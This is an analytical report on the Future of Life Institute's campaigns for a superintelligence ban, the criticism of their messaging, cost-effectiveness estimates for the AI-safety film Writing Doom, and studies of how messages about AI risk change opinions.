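FLI's open letters have become broader. The 2023 letter demanded a six-month pause. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The first signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement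 later gathered more than 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

FLI released a poll with the statement, and its press release is online as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because the 95% includes everyone who was undecided or wanted some regulation. The figure it does support, 64%, is still a clear majority.

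In 2026 FLI began campaigning on a larger scale. In *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) announced Protect What's Human, which could spend up to $8 million, more than a hundred times the 2024 prize money, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In March FLI joined unions, religious organisations and other campaign groups in backing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and it later gathered more than 650 people in Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. On 18 November it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The same day the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, led a statement on the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people had signed it by the time Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote *AISN #86*.

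The message of Protect What's Human has little in common with the 2024 brief. Its advertisements refer to hands that "carve, shape, teach and care", and its launch notice focuses on lost jobs and children harmed by chatbots. Neither explains why a superintelligence might escape human control. If the Seismic Foundation is right about what worries people, this is probably a better way to win support for regulation, but FLI's largest public campaign then leaves out the argument that Superintelligence Imagined was meant to teach.

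### Critics of FLI's messaging

The most serious criticism is that FLI wins agreement by leaving out how a ban would work. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, made this criticism of the 2025 statement in an exchange recorded by Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He argued that people sign because the statement sounds reasonable, but that no policy that carried it out "would feel nice to sign". A ban would work only if it could be enforced everywhere, and Ball feared a global body with that much power. He also couldn't see how researchers would show that superintelligence was safe if the ban stopped their work.

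Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child-labour laws are much easier to implement. Tegmark is right that a demand can come before a detailed law, but his analogy doesn't resolve Ball's worry about enforcement. A country can protect its own children whatever its neighbours do, while a ban on superintelligence fails if one capable country ignores it. Aguirre's essay addresses part of this worry, since inspectors can count computing power, though they would still need access to every country with enough chips. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, objects that Ball leaves only two choices, an all-powerful authority or building superintelligence as soon as possible, and that there must be others.

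Mowshowitz was glad of the 2023 letter at the time but now thinks he was wrong, because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as though all of them had wanted the pause it called for. This is one observer's impression, but he shares FLI's fears.

Other critics focus on FLI's funding. Nirit Weiss-Blatt points out in Techdirt that FLI gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned about existential risk, and that a documentary then presented the center's Tristan Harris as a neutral figure between the two camps. The center also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so the coalition is somewhat less independent of FLI than the list of signatories suggests. It is harder to question the independence of the American Federation of Teachers or the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which also signed.

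David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. FLI responds to such charges by saying its support crosses party lines, and Aguirre says Protect What's Human "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human". Some critics on the other side think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms happening now. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) mocked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on extinction with Tegmark. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into rival camps had polarised the field just as AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Her organisation had signed FLI's declaration the month before.

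## Audience figures, cost estimates and experiments on persuasion

*Writing Doom* had about 500,000 views in September 2025, nearly eleven months after it won the contest. Trazzi (2025) gave this figure in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good cost-effectively. Another user there gave 507,000. These seem to be the latest dated counts, so the total is probably higher now.

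Comparable figures for the other twelve works are hard to find. The Future of Life Institute's contest page gives none, and online graphic novels and short stories usually have no public view counter. Some works probably received far more attention than others. Trazzi, who makes videos about AI, says that YouTube gives a video that is 10% better much more than 10% extra promotion, and *Writing Doom* also had a grand prize to draw viewers.

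*Writing Doom* had half a million views in 2025, which is a lot for a 27-minute film of people arguing in a room, but other videos on the subject have had far more. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, runs a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Its film *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* has passed 10 million views, about twenty times as many, and another of its films has passed 3 million.

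### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to measure which AI safety videos give donors the most for their money, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. Their basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person. They multiply a video's viewer-minutes by three judgements of quality and divide the result by its cost:

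quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures the value of the audience. A random person from anywhere in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence or at a turning point in their career counts for more. Qf measures how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with a minute by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. An evaluator who most wants people to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause.

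Abramovitch and Chen count the creators' time as a cost even when it was unpaid, since the creators could have earned money elsewhere. For *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, they added $75,000 of staff time to about $51,000 of spending. They subtract income from advertising and sponsors.

A commenter on their post worked out a figure for *Writing Doom*, leaving out the quality adjustments:

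507,000 views × 27 minutes × 1/3 watched = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

Dividing that by the $20,000 grand prize gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. But the prize is only a stand-in for the film's cost, which Shepherd doesn't seem to have published. Trazzi guessed that she spent less than $20,000, and perhaps less than $10,000, not counting her time. If she spent $20,000 and the unpaid time was worth 1.5 times that, roughly the ratio at 80,000 Hours, the film cost $50,000 and the figure falls to 91 viewer-minutes per dollar.

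FLI also couldn't pay for *Writing Doom* alone, because it didn't know in advance which entry would find an audience, and it paid five other winners. Dividing the film's viewer-minutes by the whole $70,000 prize pool gives about 65 viewer-minutes per dollar. This figure leaves out any views of the other twelve works, which would raise it, and the costs of FLI staff, the judges' time and whatever the creators spent beyond their prizes, which would lower it. Both estimates also credit the contest with all of the film's views, which is right only if Shepherd would not have made the film without it.

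The share of a video that viewers watch is also a guess. Abramovitch and Chen assumed one third, based on conversations with creators, and one creator's own data gave about 30–35%. Trazzi replied that viewers watch about 40% of a good 12-minute video but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. *Writing Doom* is between the two in length. The table shows how much the result depends on the share watched.

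| Viewer-minutes per dollar, unadjusted | 12% watched | One third watched | 40% watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand prize only ($20,000) | 82 | 228 | 274 |
| Whole prize pool ($70,000) | 23 | 65 | 78 |

Paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys far less attention per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen put the price at about three cents for a 15-second view, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Even the lowest figure in the table is nearly three times that. If people watched a third of *Writing Doom*, advertising would be the better buy only if the film's true cost exceeded about $570,000. The comparison slightly favors advertising, because it leaves out the cost of making the advertised video and counts viewers who didn't choose to watch it. If Shepherd or FLI paid to promote *Writing Doom*, though, that money should be included in the film's cost.

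The film's figure of 228 can't be compared directly with the 150–300 per dollar that Abramovitch and Chen report for good AI safety channels, because their range includes quality adjustments and the 228 doesn't. These adjustments can be large. Miles's audience got a Qa of 12 and that of Rational Animations, an animation studio, got 4, largely because nearly everyone Abramovitch asked about AI safety YouTubers named Miles first. There were also disputes over the raw data. Abramovitch and Chen gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a score of 18, while Trazzi, using his own viewing data and a lower cost, calculated 389.

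They later added the film to the unadjusted list in their spreadsheet, telling the commenter that Shepherd had sent numbers and that they still had to make the quality adjustments. Their entry should be more reliable than the commenter's calculation if it uses Shepherd's own viewing data, but the discussion doesn't give the result.

### Watching and acting

Viewer-minutes matter only for what they lead to. Another commenter compared them to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, when donors care about how many cases of malaria the nets prevent.

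Trazzi makes this objection in more detail, arguing that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. He would instead multiply views by successful calls to action per view. His example is a video that the YouTube channel Siliconversations released in May 2025, which showed viewers how to email their representatives about AI in 17 seconds with a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video that ControlAI made with Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to, led to many fewer emails, which means fewer than one for every 700 views.

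Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations spent the entire video asking for emails, whereas most creators discuss the risk in general and leave a link below. This seems right, though emails per view isn't the same as the share of viewers who acted, since one person can send several. If a campaign wants emails, counting them is better than counting minutes watched, but nobody has measured what the emails achieved.

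By this standard *Writing Doom* would probably score badly, because Shepherd wrote it to introduce ideas, not to get viewers to do one particular thing. The commenter who did the calculation didn't expect the film to create AI safety researchers, but thought it had probably helped to shift the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. They also guessed that a short film changes more minds per minute than an ordinary explanatory video. Trazzi admits that counting immediate actions may be short-sighted, since a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. He also thinks an original story like Shepherd's would change a viewer's mind more than another video about a familiar scenario.

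Michael Dickens, a forum user, suspects that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch agrees that later minutes count for less, but only slightly, and asks when anyone last acted on a video of under a minute. If Dickens is right, view counts are the better measure. *Writing Doom* had about 25 views per dollar of its prize. On Dickens's list, Trazzi's TikTok clips had 217 views per dollar and Miles's videos had 7, almost the reverse of their order under Abramovitch and Chen's method.

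The defence of *Writing Doom* is plausible, but it rests on intuition. YouTube's statistics don't measure changes in opinion, and the 80,000 Hours video team, which has a much larger audience, has said that it doesn't know whether its films change anyone's behaviour. Measuring a film's effect on opinion requires asking people what they believe before and after they watch it.

### Experiments on messages about AI risk

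No published experiment seems to have tested any of the contest's works. The nearest evidence comes from studies of articles, a public talk and personalised stories.

A single reading can change what people say about AI, at least for a few minutes. Hou, Hao and colleagues questioned 815 people in the United States before and after they read a packet of articles (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Most read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, some of which described the software in human terms. Describing it that way made little or no difference to their views. This is mildly reassuring about *Writing Doom*, whose characters say that an AI "wants" things, though the study didn't test drama.

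Another 97 people read extracts about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that their survey could detect a change, and they found a substantial one. The questions covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might become unable to switch it off, whether it will replace workers, how much safety tests help and whether AI is good for society.

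Each participant received $16.50, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. Someone who finds *Writing Doom* on YouTube is not paid to watch and can stop after three minutes. The participants also answered straight after reading, when the warning was fresh and they could probably guess its purpose.

Newcomers may be easier to persuade than people who know the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a roughly hour-long talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction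 or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% didn't change their answer.

The average change varied widely with how much people had already heard about the subject. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but these numbers are too small to mean much. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger rise wasn't simply a result of starting lower.

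This is encouraging for FLI, which wanted to reach people who had never encountered these ideas, but the evidence is weak. The study had no comparison group or follow-up. One of its two authors was the speaker, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him even in an anonymous poll. They also rated their familiarity only after the event, so people who were surprised by the talk may have described themselves as newcomers. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues had asked a similar question in 2023.

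A survey of AI experts produced findings consistent with the Harvard results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the survey gave the experts different readings on safety. They generally liked the texts, especially an extract by Stuart Russell on alignment, and became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Hardly anyone has checked whether such changes last. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about these risks, wrote in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post that 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing the group's media work. The group measured this with surveys, and also tried the method on some YouTube videos. It multiplied its results by its estimated readership and claimed to have changed about 1.8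 million minds. That calculation is doubtful because survey respondents have usually read an article more attentively than a typical newspaper reader, and the founder admits that the readership figures may be too high. Multiplying 22% by the views of *Writing Doom* would have the same problem.

The best recent evidence on stories comes from subjects other than AI risk. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life under some future policy. They ran two experiments, one on science funding with 1,007 people and one on satellite cybersecurity with 894. Some participants wrote such a story, some read an expert's short account of the same topic, and some used the system to write about something unrelated.

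The personal stories made the risk feel closer than the expert's account did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and a gain of 0.38 would put the average story-writer above about 65% of those who read the expert's account. Compared with unrelated writing, the gains were 0.80 for science funding and 0.90 for satellites.

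The stories had less consistent effects on policy opinions. Compared with unrelated writing, they shifted opinions on satellites by 0.67 standard deviations but opinions on science funding by only 0.10, which could be chance. Compared with the expert's account, the shifts were 0.54 for satellites and 0.16 for science funding.

The contest's films and stories are the same for everyone, so they resemble the expert's account more than the personal stories. Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives a rough estimate of that account's own effect. It seems to have made the risks feel closer by about half a standard deviation but hardly changed what people wanted done about them. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't design the experiments to show this, and a good film may do better than a short text. Still, the estimate gives some reason to doubt that a viewer who finds superintelligence more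 real after *Writing Doom* will also want a different policy.

Shepherd has been collecting evidence more informally. When she released her next film, she asked forum readers to show it to people they wished understood AI better and report how those people reacted. These reports can help a director see which scenes work, but they probably skew positive, because friends are polite and readers are more likely to report a conversation that went well.

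FLI could run a proper test by randomly assigning several hundred paid participants to watch *Writing Doom*, an ordinary explanatory video or an unrelated comedy, then questioning them that day and again a month later. At the rate Hou and colleagues paid, 900 participants would cost $14,850 before fees and staff time, less than the grand prize the film won.
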